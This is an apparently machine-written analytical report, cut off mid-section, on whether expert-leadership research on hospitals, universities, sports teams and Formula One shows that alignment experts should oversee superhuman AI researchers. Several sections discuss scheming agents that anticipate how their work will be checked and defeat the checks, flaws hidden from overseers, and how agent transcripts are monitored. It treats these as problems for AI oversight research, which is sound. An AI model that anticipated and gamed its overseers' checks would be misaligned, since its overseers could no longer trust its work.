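# What studies of expert leaders can and cannot tell us about directing superhuman AI researchers

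## Why would studies of human leaders matter for directing AI researchers?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. One leading proposal is to have AI systems do most of this research while people choose the directions and judge the results. If that works, people will eventually direct AI researchers (AI systems that do research) that are better at research than they are.

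Managers have long faced a milder version of the problem of directing researchers more capable than themselves. Hospital administrators run hospitals full of surgeons, and university presidents run departments whose research they could not do. In a small literature, management scholars and economists have asked whether such organisations do better under a leader who has practised the main work at a high level, and have mostly answered yes. It is less clear whether good alignment researchers should therefore direct the AI systems that do alignment research.

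### What alignment researchers do

An alignment researcher might test whether a model answers honestly when a lie would score better, train a small model to have a hidden flaw and see whether the usual tests find it, or look for signs of deception inside the network. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, point out that nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what happens. Researchers instead rely on indirect measures like these and have to judge how much they reveal. People who work on making AI more capable have an easier time because they can train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat.

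Some judgements in alignment research are what Bowkis and colleagues call hard to supervise. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear criteria of success, and people make systematic errors in judging it. Deciding what ten honesty experiments on one model imply about its more capable successor is probably such a task. Writing the code for an experiment is not, because a competent person can check whether it runs and does what it should.

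### The plan to delegate the research

Bowkis and colleagues sketch the plan, drawing on several earlier proposals, roughly like this:

1. Developers build AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little help) that can do the practical part of alignment work, such as writing code, running experiments and designing tests. They confirm that these agents are not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective.
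2. The agents and their human colleagues study the next, more capable generation of agents. They produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the new generation is not scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy the new generation, which then joins the research on the one after it.
3. Once agents outperform humans at every relevant alignment task, people hand them the main responsibility for the research.

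The hope is that neighbouring generations stay close enough in ability for each to do the research that its successor requires.

The human job changes as agents do more of the research. Early on, people set the targets and put the safety assessments together themselves, so they make most of the difficult judgements. Later, the agents invent methods and metrics, propose directions and increasingly write the assessments, while people evaluate the output, steer at a high level and allocate resources. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role at that stage to that of a funding body judging the results of a grant.

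The comparison is a good one, but it makes the problem look slightly easier than it is. A funding body can send a report on a physics grant to other physicists, but by the third step of the plan, no human researchers would be as capable as the AI whose work needed review. The remaining work includes steering a body of research and dividing resources among its branches, which Bowkis and colleagues count among the important tasks that are hard to supervise.

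In this report, an overseer is the person who sets an AI researcher's tasks and accepts or rejects its work. A superhuman AI researcher is an AI system that is better than the best humans at all the research tasks people give it.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

On the laboratories' own figures, AI systems were doing a good deal of AI research work by the autumn of 2026. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported a September announcement by Anthropic, the maker of Claude. That was the share for August, up from under 1 per cent in February, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026). Claude "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. None of the work Anthropic measured ran without people, and Claude models did the rating. Anthropic also stated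 in its stock-market listing filing that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to its code in September, according to *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (Business Standard). *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Infobae, 2026) noted that Anthropic did not define a "contribution" and acknowledged that no outside party had verified several of its operating metrics. Code is also only part of the job, as Kwa (2026), a researcher at the non-profit evaluator METR, pointed out when discussing an earlier Anthropic figure of eight times more code per day. On his modelling assumptions, even that figure implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output.

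The nearest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after eleven weeks of work with the company's internal data. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI, but found that human researchers were still in control and used the models largely as assistants. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify many of these findings.

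None of these figures is specific to alignment research, which may well lag behind. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported METR's warning that its benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and could overstate the real improvement. Much of alignment research is not easy to verify. Still, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher that can advance both deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express.

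Anthropic's September announcement also gives some idea of how agents are supervised at this scale. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. Its automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer, IT之家 reported. The monitors check how the agents behave and don't assess the quality of their research. Still, a manager of such a workforce will see very little of its work first-hand.

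### Expert leaders and generalist managers

An expert leader is a leader with deep knowledge of, and high ability in, the main work of the organisation. Goodall (2012), in *A Theory of Expert Leadership*, writes the idea as a formula:

EL = f(IK, IE, LC)

In Goodall's account, expert leadership depends on inherent knowledge, industry experience and leadership capabilities. She does not specify how the three combine, but she expects each to go with better performance. Inherent knowledge is the main one. It combines technical knowledge, gained through education and practice, with high ability at the work itself. Industry experience is time spent in the sector. Leadership capabilities include management skill, so a brilliant surgeon who cannot manage a budget would not fit her definition. She contrasts specialists who have learned to manage with managers who never mastered the specialism.

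That second person is a generalist manager, a leader trained in management who has not practised the main work to a high standard. Goodall counts even a career hospital administrator who knows health policy and finance thoroughly as a generalist, because the main work of a hospital is medicine. By the same rule, a person who had run operations at an AI company for ten years would be a generalist if put in charge of alignment research.

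Goodall reviews studies of research teams, universities, hospitals, basketball and motor racing in which expert leaders are associated with better results. These findings are relevant to AI oversight because a generalist in charge of specialists directs people who know more about the work than she does, and there is little other data on who does that job well. Nobody can yet run such a study with superhuman AI researchers as the staff, but Bowkis and colleagues suggest experiments that use the gap between human experts and non-experts. A researcher would pick a task that a specialist can check and a non-specialist cannot, give the non-specialist a method of oversight, and score the result against the specialist's verdict. Leadership researchers have been observing a similar gap in real organisations, with much less control over it.

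These studies also matter for deciding who should oversee AI researchers. A senior alignment researcher who spends her days reviewing AI output has less time for her own research. If a capable generalist could do the job equally well, her time would be better spent on that research.

### The inference in three premises

The argument from human leaders to AI oversight is rarely set out in full. It seems to need these premises:

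1. Among humans, organisations do better under expert leaders, and they do better because of the leader's expertise.
2. The reason they do better also applies when the staff are AI researchers.
3. That reason still applies when no human is an expert relative to the AI.

**Thus:** alignment experts should direct the AI systems that do alignment research.

Premise 1 is a causal claim, but most of the evidence is correlational. For example, a hospital that is already excellent may find it easier to attract a distinguished doctor as its chief executive.

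Premise 2 depends on what the reason is, and Goodall proposes several. Some are social, such as the influence a leader gains when staff respect them for having done the work. An AI researcher seems unlikely to produce better experiments because its overseer has a distinguished publication record. Other reasons concern judgement, such as the ability to tell a promising idea from a poor one, and these seem more likely to apply to directing AI researchers.

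Premise 3 depends on a distinction between absolute and relative expertise that rarely matters among humans. Absolute expertise is how much leaders know about the work, and relative expertise is how much they know compared with their subordinates. A Nobel laureate who takes over a laboratory has plenty of both. If she took charge of superhuman AI researchers instead, her absolute expertise would be the same, but her relative expertise would be lower than that of any manager who can match at least some of the staff. Goodall states her requirement in relative terms. For the best performance, she writes, the leader's ability in the main work should be "equal to or not less than that of the best core workers", meaning the employees who do that work. No human overseer of a superhuman AI researcher could meet this requirement if it is read literally. But if the benefits come from absolute expertise,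 the premise might still hold.

Premise 3 is not yet needed for the AI systems of late 2026. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's assessment as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. An overseer who is a good researcher can still do some important parts of the research better than the system. So the leadership studies could be a fair guide to who should direct AI researchers this year but a poor guide in later years.

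The conclusion could also be true even if the argument is bad. If premise 3 fails, experts may still be better than generalists at overseeing AI, but the case for them would have to rest on something other than studies of hospitals and basketball teams.

### Honest and strategic staff

Generalist managers run many organisations. Goodall cites a 2009 count in which doctors led only 4 per cent of American hospitals. The non-doctors who ran the rest must have had ways of coping, and an overseer who knows less than an AI researcher might hope to copy what they did. A compensating method is a practice that lets a manager get good work from staff who know more than the manager does. Examples are asking a second specialist to check the first one's work and judging staff by their results over several years.

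The second limit on the human evidence is that many compensating methods assume the staff are honest. An honest subordinate reports what they know truthfully, even when a false report would benefit them and go unnoticed. Suppose a driver who knows nothing about brakes takes her car to a garage. An honest mechanic tells her that the pads will last another year, although he could have sold her a new set without her ever finding out. She can rely on his answer without knowing anything about brakes herself.

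Now suppose the driver always asks to see the old part. This works on a mechanic who charges for replacements he never made and doesn't think about how customers might check. A strategic mechanic notices her habit and keeps a worn brake pad in a drawer to show her. In general, a strategic subordinate foresees how the work will be checked and adapts to the check to pursue their own goals. The driver's method is worse than useless against such a person, because she leaves more confident than if she had never asked.

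The first step of the delegation plan requires developers to confirm that their agents are not scheming, and a scheming agent is a strategic subordinate in this sense. An overseer who checks for scheming with a method that works only on honest or unstrategic staff has assumed the answer to her question. Even a sound confirmation would leave part of the problem unsolved. Bowkis and colleagues argue that agents with no hidden objective could still produce research whose errors human reviewers miss.

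## What do the leadership studies find, and do they show cause?

The argument's first premise contains two claims. The first, that organisations do better under expert leaders, has fairly good support in the few settings studied. The second, that the leaders' expertise is the reason, has much less support, because nobody in these studies assigned leaders to organisations at random, and expert leaders and successful organisations could end up together for several other reasons.

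A study's design determines how many of those other explanations a researcher can rule out. The weakest studies here look at a single year, and the best compare the same team under different leaders.

### Snapshots of hospitals and research teams

In *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (2011), Goodall studied the top 100 American hospitals of 2009 in each of three specialties (cancer, digestive disorders, and heart and heart surgery), taken from a widely used media ranking. She traced the careers of the 300 chief executives by hand and sorted them into physicians and non-physician managers. The hospitals led by physicians scored higher. In Goodall's later summary, having a physician chief executive was associated with 8 to 9 extra points on an 80-point quality scale, which put physician-run hospitals about 25 per cent above the average hospital. Her employer, City, University of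 London, gives the same 25 per cent in *Global Advances in the Application of ‘Expert Leadership’*, its statement on the influence of her work, but compares physician-run hospitals with those led by general managers rather than with the average hospital.

Data from a single point in time can't show whether the doctor improved the hospital or the hospital's success attracted the doctor. According to *Should physicians manage hospitals*, a VoxEU column about the study, the findings do not establish that physicians lead more effectively than professional managers, and the vital next step is to follow hospitals over time.

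The sample is also limited to hospitals that had already reached a national top 100, so the study compares very good hospitals with even better ones. An ordinary hospital can't learn much from that about whether to choose a doctor or a manager as its leader.

*Expert Leaders in a Fast-Moving Environment* (Goodall and Pogrebna, 2014) cites two further hospital studies with similar findings, neither by Goodall. Bloom, Propper and colleagues found in 2010 that hospitals performed better where more of the managers had clinical degrees. Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas found in 2013 that they performed better where more clinicians sat on the board. These independent results are useful, but they concern the mix of people in management, not the person at the top.

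The study closest to research oversight is Andrews and Farris's 1967 study of scientific teams. According to Goodall's summary, the leader's technical ability was the best predictor of a researcher's creative performance, ahead of how well the leader motivated people, maintained relationships in the group or gave staff autonomy. Barnowe got similar results in 1975. This result ought to count for more than the others because the leader of a small team presumably judges individual experiments often, as an overseer of AI researchers would, whereas a university president rarely does.

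Its design is among the weakest. Goodall and Pogrebna describe the early research-team studies as correlations from a single point in time, except for a 1969 study by Farris that used two. Gifted young scientists want to work for gifted scientists, and a laboratory director may well let them. Such a team would be creative even if its leader gave no useful advice. The top-ranked predictor could also have only a small effect.

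Other snapshot studies compare workers' job satisfaction with their supervisors' competence. Artz, Goodall and Oswald found that 1,600 British workers were more satisfied when their supervisor could do their job competently if necessary. In pooled data on 27,000 workers, satisfaction also rose with the supervisor's competence. These samples are much larger and more ordinary than a list of elite hospitals. But people who like their jobs may overrate their supervisor's competence, and job satisfaction is only loosely related to the quality of the work.

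### What a time lag adds

*Highly Cited Leaders and the Performance of Research Universities* (Goodall, 2009) followed 55 established British research universities and the 157 people who led them over roughly twenty years. Goodall measured each leader's expertise by lifetime citations, the number of times other academics had referred to the leader's work. She adjusted the counts for discipline, because a highly cited molecular biologist may have ten times as many citations as a highly cited social scientist. She measured each university's performance by its number of top-graded departments in the 1992, 1996 and 2001 Research Assessment Exercises, peer reviews of research that helped decide how much public funding each British university received.

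She didn't use league tables because she considered them possibly the least scientific measure available, since the media companies that produce them keep changing the method. A media company also produced the hospital ranking in her 2011 study, so that ranking presumably deserves some of the same suspicion.

Universities with more-cited presidents later performed better. Ten extra points on a president's adjusted citation score in the early 1990s were associated with about four more top-graded departments in 2001, or three after Goodall controlled for the university's income and the president's age and discipline.

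That is still a comparison between universities, some of which were always going to have more good departments than others. So she also looked at growth:

gain in top-graded departments, 1992 to 2001 = constant + 0.24 × president's citation score, 1990–94 + error

The estimate of 0.24 has a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of 3.27, and researchers usually treat anything above about 2 as statistically significant. At the start, presidents' scores averaged 9.6 at the ten universities that gained the most and 3.1 at the ten that gained the least.

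When Goodall split the period in two, the relationship was significant only in the first half. From 1992 to 1996, each additional point was associated with 0.13 more top-graded departments. From 1996 to 2001, the relationship was positive but not significant. She suggests that leaders probably need more than four or five years to change a university much. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why the relationship was significant over the first four years and not over the next five. The nine-year result doesn't independently confirm the four-year one, because the gain from 1992 to 2001 includes the gain from 1992 to 1996.

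The time lag rules out the possibility that a university's grades in 2001 caused it to choose a famous scholar before 1992. But governing bodies look ahead when they appoint people. A university that has just received a large donation and plans to expand its research might pick an eminent scholar to lead the expansion, and the new money would probably have raised its grades under any leader. The grades would then improve after the appointment even if the scholar had not caused the improvement.

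Goodall made two checks that slightly strengthen the case for cause. She controlled for how many top-graded departments a university already had in 1992, since weaker universities might have had more room to improve, and the relationship held. She also found that good grades in 1992 did not predict a more-cited president in 2001 (t = 0.80), which she takes as evidence against the idea that strong universities simply choose distinguished scholars because they can. But with only 55 universities, this test could easily miss a real tendency. It also doesn't show whether universities that were already improving chose more-cited presidents. In a separate worldwide comparison, Goodall had found that higher-ranked universities did have more-cited presidents.

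If 157 people led 55 universities over about twenty years, the average presidency lasted about seven years, so part of the nine-year gain will often be due to a successor. A more direct test would compare the same university's performance before and after a more-cited president replaced a less-cited one. Goodall acknowledges that she could not run this test because the data did not go back far enough.

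Goodall, McDowell and Singell (2015), in *Leadership and the Research Productivity of University Departments*, came somewhat closer to showing cause by tracking departments from when a leader took office. They studied 169 heads of 58 American economics departments between 1995 and 2010. They measured how much each department's share of the articles that American economics departments published in 11 selective journals had changed since the head's first year. Having a head with about 2,900 citations (one standard deviation) rather than none was associated with a later improvement of half a standard deviation in the department's output.

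The benefit grew more slowly as citations rose, and it peaked at around 9,100 citations. Only ten heads had more than that, so the apparent decline beyond the peak probably means little. The number of articles a head had published, weighted by journal quality, predicted nothing once citations were included. The important factor seems to be how much other economists used the work, or perhaps how famous it had made its author.

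The way departments choose their heads strengthens this study. According to Goodall and colleagues, academics often don't want the job, and departments fill it by persuasion and by a rotation that can depend as much on age as on aptitude. If economists sometimes become head just because it is their turn, good heads should be matched less closely with promising departments than good chief executives are with promising companies. The matching won't be random, since Goodall and colleagues also note that the top research universities give more weight to a candidate's research. Highly cited people might also accept the job only where things are already going well, so they added each department's own trend to the equation, and the result held.

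Some problems remain. In 2012, Goodall and colleagues counted the citations to papers that the heads had written before taking office. For somebody who became head in 1996, many of those citations will have arrived during or after the period in which the department's output was measured, and a successful department could have helped to produce them. The sample also excludes heads who served for less than two years, which may remove some of the worst failures. Goodall and colleagues rightly urge "extreme caution in causal interpretation".

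### The same team under different leaders

If a team performs better under one leader than under another, the team's history and reputation can't be the whole explanation. Sport offers data for such comparisons, and Goodall and Pogrebna collected it for every Formula One season from 1950 to 2011. A Formula One team builds and races its own car, and its leader, the team principal, usually sets the strategy, helps choose the drivers and makes the final decisions on tactics during a race. After excluding teams with collective leadership and a few leaders they could not trace, they had 141 principals, 106 teams and 17,725 race entries (one car in one race).

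Cars reached the podium, meaning the first three places, in 17 per cent of entries under principals who were former racing drivers, 16 per cent under former mechanics, 12 per cent under managers from other industries and 8 per cent under engineers with degrees.

To see how much of this belonged to the teams themselves, they estimated an equation of roughly this form:

podium = b × (principal was a driver or mechanic) + circuit + year + team + number of cars + error

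Here *b* is the difference in the chance of a podium between teams led by drivers or mechanics and teams led by managers or engineers. The "team" term gives every team its own baseline, so the equation compares Ferrari under one principal with Ferrari under another. Adding this term reduced *b* from 6.6 percentage points to about 4.

Drivers kept their advantage over managers after the team baselines were added, but mechanics lost almost all of theirs. Without the baselines, mechanics had looked nearly as good as drivers, apparently because so many of them had run famous teams. A researcher would have credited them with success that belonged to teams such as Ferrari. The 2009 hospital data allow no such correction, so we can't tell whether the doctors' advantage would survive it, as the drivers' did, or almost vanish, as the mechanics' did.

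Goodall and Pogrebna also found that principals with longer racing careers got better results. Controlling for team, circuit, year and number of cars, they estimated that ten years of racing, compared with none, was associated with a podium chance 16 percentage points higher. That difference is larger than the average podium chance, which was 14 per cent. The estimate comes only from the 45 principals who had raced, so the comparison with no racing is an extrapolation.

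The evidence is more limited than the 17,725 entries suggest. Only 35 principals were former drivers, and one long, successful tenure accounts for hundreds of entries. The team baselines limit the evidence further, because *b* then depends entirely on teams that had both kinds of principal. There were probably a few dozen such teams at most, since 141 principals were spread over 106 teams. Goodall and Pogrebna warn that their subgroups are small, and report that models allowing for differences between individual leaders gave similar results.

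The baselines also don't account for changes inside a team. For example, a former champion might take over just as a rich sponsor arrives. Teams keep their budgets largely secret, and Goodall and Pogrebna could find figures for only two seasons, 2006 and 2008. Including these figures did not change the main findings, but they cover so few of the 62 seasons that this is not very reassuring.

Their boldest claim, that a principal's racing experience matters more to results than the driver's, deserves little weight. Teams with very experienced principals reached the podium in 21 per cent of entries when the driver was also very experienced, and in 19 per cent when the driver was a newcomer. But they counted a principal's years in any kind of competitive racing and a driver's years in Formula One alone. Since drivers usually start racing as children, a "newcomer" may have raced for more than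 a decade. The entry counts are also inconsistent. One analysis includes 6,061 entries under principals who had ever raced, while the analysis of pairs includes 14,919 under principals with at least a year of racing.

The Formula One finding depends on who counts as an expert. Goodall and Pogrebna define a team's main work as racing for championship points, which makes drivers the experts and gives engineers a low level of expert knowledge. Yet they also report that teams spend most of their money on technology and that it contributes a great deal to winning. Someone asked in advance which specialists should run such a company could reasonably have answered "engineers", and the results would then have counted against expert leadership. Because a prediction about expert leaders depends on what the main work is taken to be, researchers should decide that before they see the data. It would be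 hard to decide for an alignment team, whose main work might be running experiments or judging what the results mean.

Basketball raises fewer doubts of this sort, since the main work is clearly playing basketball. Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 219 seasons of coaching by 68 NBA coaches between 1996 and 2003. Goodall and Pogrebna report that coaches who had been brilliant players won a larger share of their games and did better in the playoffs. According to Goodall, the link was stronger for former All-Stars, the most outstanding players.

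Coaches had typically played some twenty years before they coached, so a team's current wins cannot have made its coach a star player. But those wins could have attracted a star to the job. The best evidence against this is Goodall and Pogrebna's report that coaches' effects were visible within the first 12 months of a new appointment. A team that was already improving slowly would be less likely to change so quickly. But a club ambitious enough to hire a famous coach may also sign better players that summer, which could explain a quick improvement too.

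### Expertise or general ability?

Even if appointing an expert improves an organisation, the expertise may not be the cause. People who reach the top of a difficult profession tend to be clever, determined and well connected, and these qualities would help them to run almost anything. Selection could exaggerate this effect. Few American hospitals have a doctor in charge, and if boards prefer professional managers out of habit, a doctor has to be exceptional to get the job. Doctor-led hospitals would then do better on average even if medical knowledge were useless to a chief executive.

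Management skill is another possible explanation. McCormack, Propper and Smith interviewed 248 department heads at 112 British universities in 2013 and found that better-managed departments did better at both research and teaching. Differences in resources did not explain the result. If highly cited heads also manage better, their management explains some of their departments' success. This is consistent with Goodall's theory, in which a leader needs both expertise and management skill. But somebody choosing an overseer wants to know what the expertise adds, and studies can show that only if they measure management skill separately. Goodall and Pogrebna acknowledge that they had no data on management skill.

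The researchers try to answer the worry that former drivers succeed because of personality. They point out that former mechanics also did fairly well, and that there is no obvious reason for mechanics and drivers to have similar personalities. This argument is weakened because the mechanics' advantage did not hold up in the comparison within teams. The effect of longer racing careers is more persuasive evidence, though it surely takes an unusual character to last ten years as a racing driver. Cars crashed in 10 to 13 per cent of entries under very experienced former drivers and in 12 to 15 per cent under principals who had never raced. Good advice from a former driver might explain that difference, but so might a better car.

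Economists sometimes test whether leaders matter by studying deaths in office. A sudden death removes a leader at a moment unrelated to how the organisation is doing, so any change that follows is probably due to the loss. Goodall cites work by Jones and Olken on 57 national leaders who died, in which economic growth changed afterwards, and a Danish study in which companies became less profitable after their chief executive died. She could not use this method because so few university presidents die in post. It would also have answered only part of her question, because somebody still chooses the successor, and whether that person is an expert depends on the same factors that make other appointments hard to interpret.

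The closest thing to a deliberate trial in Goodall's own work is from South Australia. According to City, University of London, the state's mental health service was in crisis in 2014, and psychiatrists used her research to argue for a change in who ran it. Psychiatrists then took over leadership positions from managers without clinical training. Waiting times for acute patients halved, and emergency departments became less crowded. This is encouraging, but services in crisis often improve once a government starts paying attention to them, and there was no similar service for comparison. The account also comes from a university arguing that its own research had influence, and it is supported by letters from people involved in the change.

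A reform that changed the way many hospitals recruit their chief executives would be a much better test, particularly if it took effect at some hospitals earlier than others. If trained managers replaced doctors who had never studied management, and patients did better, that would be a good reason to stop appointing doctors on medical reputation alone. But it would not show that medical knowledge is useless to a chief executive, because the new leaders would also have more management training. Isolating the effect of medical knowledge would require comparing doctors and non-doctors with the same management training.

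### How large is the effect?

Goodall and Pogrebna write that expert knowledge explains on average 15 per cent of performance, but this number is hard to rely on because they don't show how they arrived at it. Their survey of earlier work reports that presidents' citations explained 16 per cent of the variance in university performance and that heads' citations explained about 7.5 per cent in economics departments. In their own Formula One data, whether the principal had been a driver or mechanic explained less than 1 per cent of the variance in podiums before they added any controls, partly because the result of a single car in a single race depends on many chance events. Still, an average of 15 per cent does not obviously follow from these figures.

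Estimates of how much chief executives matter in total are no more consistent. Goodall and Pogrebna list studies that put the leader's share of the variation in company performance at 4, 15, 30 and nearly 40 per cent. If the 4 per cent figure were right, one characteristic of the leader would explain more of the variation than all of the leader's characteristics together.

If presidents' citations explain 16 per cent of the variance in how universities perform, then knowing the citations reduces the unexplained variance by 16 per cent. This doesn't mean that a university would do 16 per cent better under a highly cited president, because the figure could be just as high if good universities attracted eminent scholars who then did nothing as president. For the same reason, the figure can't be used to estimate how much an AI company would gain by putting an alignment expert in charge.

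### How much to believe

The studies consistently link leaders who are better specialists to better results in research teams, universities, economics departments, leading hospitals, basketball and motor racing. The exceptions were limited to particular results, such as the lack of a relationship in universities after 1996. Staff in these settings are highly skilled, and Goodall notes that researchers chose the settings partly because performance is easier to measure there. She thinks the theory may extend to other kinds of organisation, but these studies can't show whether it does.

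The studies' findings point in a consistent direction, but this would be more convincing if they came from more researchers. Goodall wrote or co-wrote the studies of university presidents, department heads, physician chief executives, coaches and team principals. Any mistaken assumption she favours could affect all five, though shared authorship does not make them wrong. A reviewer of her book on university presidents in The Montana Professor (2010) agreed that nobody else had tried to establish the link between a leader's scholarship and a university's performance, but complained that she seemed to expect repetition to win acceptance. The hospital studies by Bloom and Veronesi and the early work on scientific teams are useful because they come from other researchers, although none of them settles the causal question.

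The public versions of the research are more confident than the papers. Bayes Business School's *Putting the experts in charge*, a summary for general readers, says the evidence is "clear" that experts in knowledge-intensive organisations need other experts to lead them. Readers who read only the summary will believe something much stronger than is consistent with the warning about extreme caution.

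Whether better researchers make better leaders is also a different question from whether experts lead better than generalists. The economics departments were all led by economists, and the university study compared more-cited presidents with less-cited ones. Only the hospital and Formula One studies directly compared specialists with managers from outside the specialism. The hospital study used data from a single point in time, and the Formula One study relied on a few dozen former racing drivers.

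Among humans, leaders of skilled specialists probably do better work if they are good at the specialism themselves, and it is more likely than not that their expertise is part of the reason. The size of the benefit is unknown. For research, the most useful comparison would be between a strong researcher and a capable manager with no research record, each directing similar teams, but none of these studies makes that comparison.

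## Can the finding be extended to a leader less able than every subordinate?

Even if expertise makes human leaders better, applying this finding to superhuman AI researchers requires the argument's third premise. That premise is that a leader's expertise still helps when the staff are better at the work than any available leader.

Some human leaders are worse at the main work than everyone they lead. A hospital chief executive with no medical training is a worse surgeon than every surgeon on the staff, yet the non-physicians in Goodall's hospital study all ran hospitals that ranked among America's best. If one surgeon's results looked odd, though, the chief executive could ask another surgeon, whereas an overseer of superhuman AI researchers would have no human to ask. So these hospitals show that an organisation can do well when its leader can't do the main work, but that is a much easier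 case than one in which no human can do it.

### Absolute and relative expertise in the studies

A leader's absolute expertise is their ability at the main work, L. Their relative expertise is L − S, where S is the staff's ability at the same work.

If every laboratory in a sample had equally good scientists, ranking the directors by ability would give the same order as ranking them by how far their ability exceeded their scientists'. A researcher would find the same correlation with results whichever of the two mattered.

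Real samples are less uniform than that, but Goodall and her co-authors mostly studied organisations where nearly all the staff are close to the top of the human range of ability. They usually measured the leader's ability and the organisation's results, but did not separately measure the staff's ability.

Measuring the staff would not be enough to settle the matter either. Take the simplest equation for each possibility, where b is the value of the leader's expertise, and c and d are the direct contribution of the staff's own ability:

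absolute expertise matters: performance = b × L + c × S

relative expertise matters: performance = b × (L − S) + d × S = b × L + (d − b) × S

Both equations simplify to a number times L plus a number times S. A statistician could estimate the coefficient of S but couldn't tell whether it was c or d − b, because nobody has a separate figure for how much good staff contribute.

Good leaders also tend to have good staff, which makes it even harder to vary one without the other. *Substitution and complementarity between managers and subordinates* (Bridgewater, Kahn and Goodall, 2011) found this pattern in English football. In the top division, the Premier League, 52 per cent of managers had played both for their country and in its top league, compared with 14 per cent of those in the fourth tier.

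Artz, Goodall and Oswald came closest to comparing supervisors' ability with their workers' by asking whether supervisors could do their workers' jobs, but a supervisor who can do a job competently may still be far from the best at it.

A better test would measure whether an increase in the leader's ability helps less as the staff improve. If it helps as much with brilliant staff as with ordinary ones, there is some hope that an overseer's ability would still help with superhuman staff.

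### What Goodall's theory requires of a leader

In Goodall's theory, how much expertise a leader needs depends on how skilled the staff are. She proposes that an expert leader should be as skilled as "the top 10% core workers in the organization". The leader's knowledge must be "commensurate" with theirs so that the leader can communicate with, guide and influence them. She expects a laboratory working at the highest level to gain more from having a Nobel laureate in charge than a laboratory that tests fairly simple things would.

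The 10 per cent version is a little easier for a human leader of humans to meet. In a department of fifty, she would have to be about as good as the fifth-best person rather than the best. A human leading superhuman AI researchers would find it no easier. If the researchers are all copies of one model, the top tenth are about as able as the rest, and even the weakest system in a mixed group would be better than any human at every research task people gave it. So no human leader could meet either standard in the theory as stated.

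The theory doesn't predict disaster, because the stricter proposition is about optimal performance and Goodall doesn't estimate how much an organisation loses when its leader falls short. She also gives no way to choose between two people who both fall far short, such as a leading alignment researcher and a career administrator. Preferring the researcher means relying on her broader claim that more knowledge of the main work goes with better performance.

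The leadership studies test this broader claim, but none of them compares leaders who matched their best staff with leaders who fell just below. In the economics departments, the benefit of a head's citations levelled off at the top. We would expect this if a department gains nothing more once its head is as good as the best professors, but we would also expect it from ordinary diminishing returns.

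Goodall suggests that outstanding experts may be more willing than other leaders to hire people more able than themselves, and she counts this as a benefit. But a leader who kept doing so would soon fall below the standard Goodall recommends. Goodall would presumably think the better staff were worth it. If so, her standard is more useful for choosing a leader for a given staff than for predicting what happens when the staff become more able than their leader.

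### A worked example with invented numbers

An example can show how much depends on the size of the gap. The numbers and the formula here are invented. Suppose that a subordinate's work contains a flaw, and the leader's chance of spotting it is:

chance = 1 / (1 + exp(S − L − k))

L and S are the abilities of the leader and the subordinate on the same scale, exp is the exponential function, and k is how much easier it is to judge the work than to do it. S is included because more able researchers probably make subtler mistakes. If judging is as hard as doing (k = 0), a leader as able as the subordinate catches half the flaws.

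Compare a generalist with an ability of 2 and an expert with an ability of 5:

| Subordinate's ability (S) | How much easier judging is (k) | Flaws the generalist catches (L = 2) | Flaws the expert catches (L = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 11 | 0 | 0.01% | 0.25% |
| 11 | 6 | 5% | 50% |

With a human subordinate at 5, the expert is useful and the generalist is nearly useless. When an AI at 11 replaces the human and k stays at zero, the expert is still better, and the expert's relative lead grows from catching about ten times as many flaws as the generalist to about twenty times as many. But out of 10,000 flaws the expert would catch 25 and the generalist one, so neither is an adequate check, and the larger ratio does not show that expertise matters more.

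A ranking of leaders can therefore stay the same even when none of them is good enough any longer. The leadership studies can suggest that a hospital would do better under one sort of person than another, but no comparison between existing hospitals will show whether the better of the two is good enough for a much harder job.

In the last row, judging is easier than doing by six points, which cancels the AI's six-point advantage over the human subordinate and restores the original figures. The result therefore depends on k. It would have to be about 9 for the expert to catch 95 per cent of the AI's flaws, and about 12 for the generalist to do the same. Any method that made judging three points easier would help as much as the expert's entire advantage. The leadership studies do not measure k, and people who work on AI oversight disagree about whether it is large for alignment research.

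The formula uses a single k for all tasks, which makes oversight look easier than it is. For tasks that are hard to supervise, k may be close to zero, and a subordinate who hides flaws would make judging even harder.

But the formula also leaves out how many flaws there are, and a more able researcher should make fewer honest mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 pieces of work by human staff have a flaw and the expert catches half, so 10 get through. If one in every 100 pieces of the AI's work has a flaw, at most one gets through, even if nobody checks anything. Poor oversight of a superhuman AI might be tolerable if honest mistakes were the only worry, but not if the flaws came from the AI's goals, because there is no reason to expect a more able system to have fewer flaws of that kind.

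### What happened when the players were better

Bridgewater, Kahn and Goodall's football study deserves more attention than the other leadership studies here because it examines how the value of a leader's expertise changes with the ability of the staff. It covers English clubs from 1994 to 2007. For each club and season, the researchers recorded the manager's playing career and years of managing experience. They measured the players' skill by the club's payroll relative to the league average, on the reasonable assumption that better players earn more.

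Their method, a frontier production function, estimates how high a team with a given payroll could finish in the league and how far short it fell. The manager's qualities can affect the shortfall. The main results come from 333 Premier League observations, each covering one manager at one club in one season.

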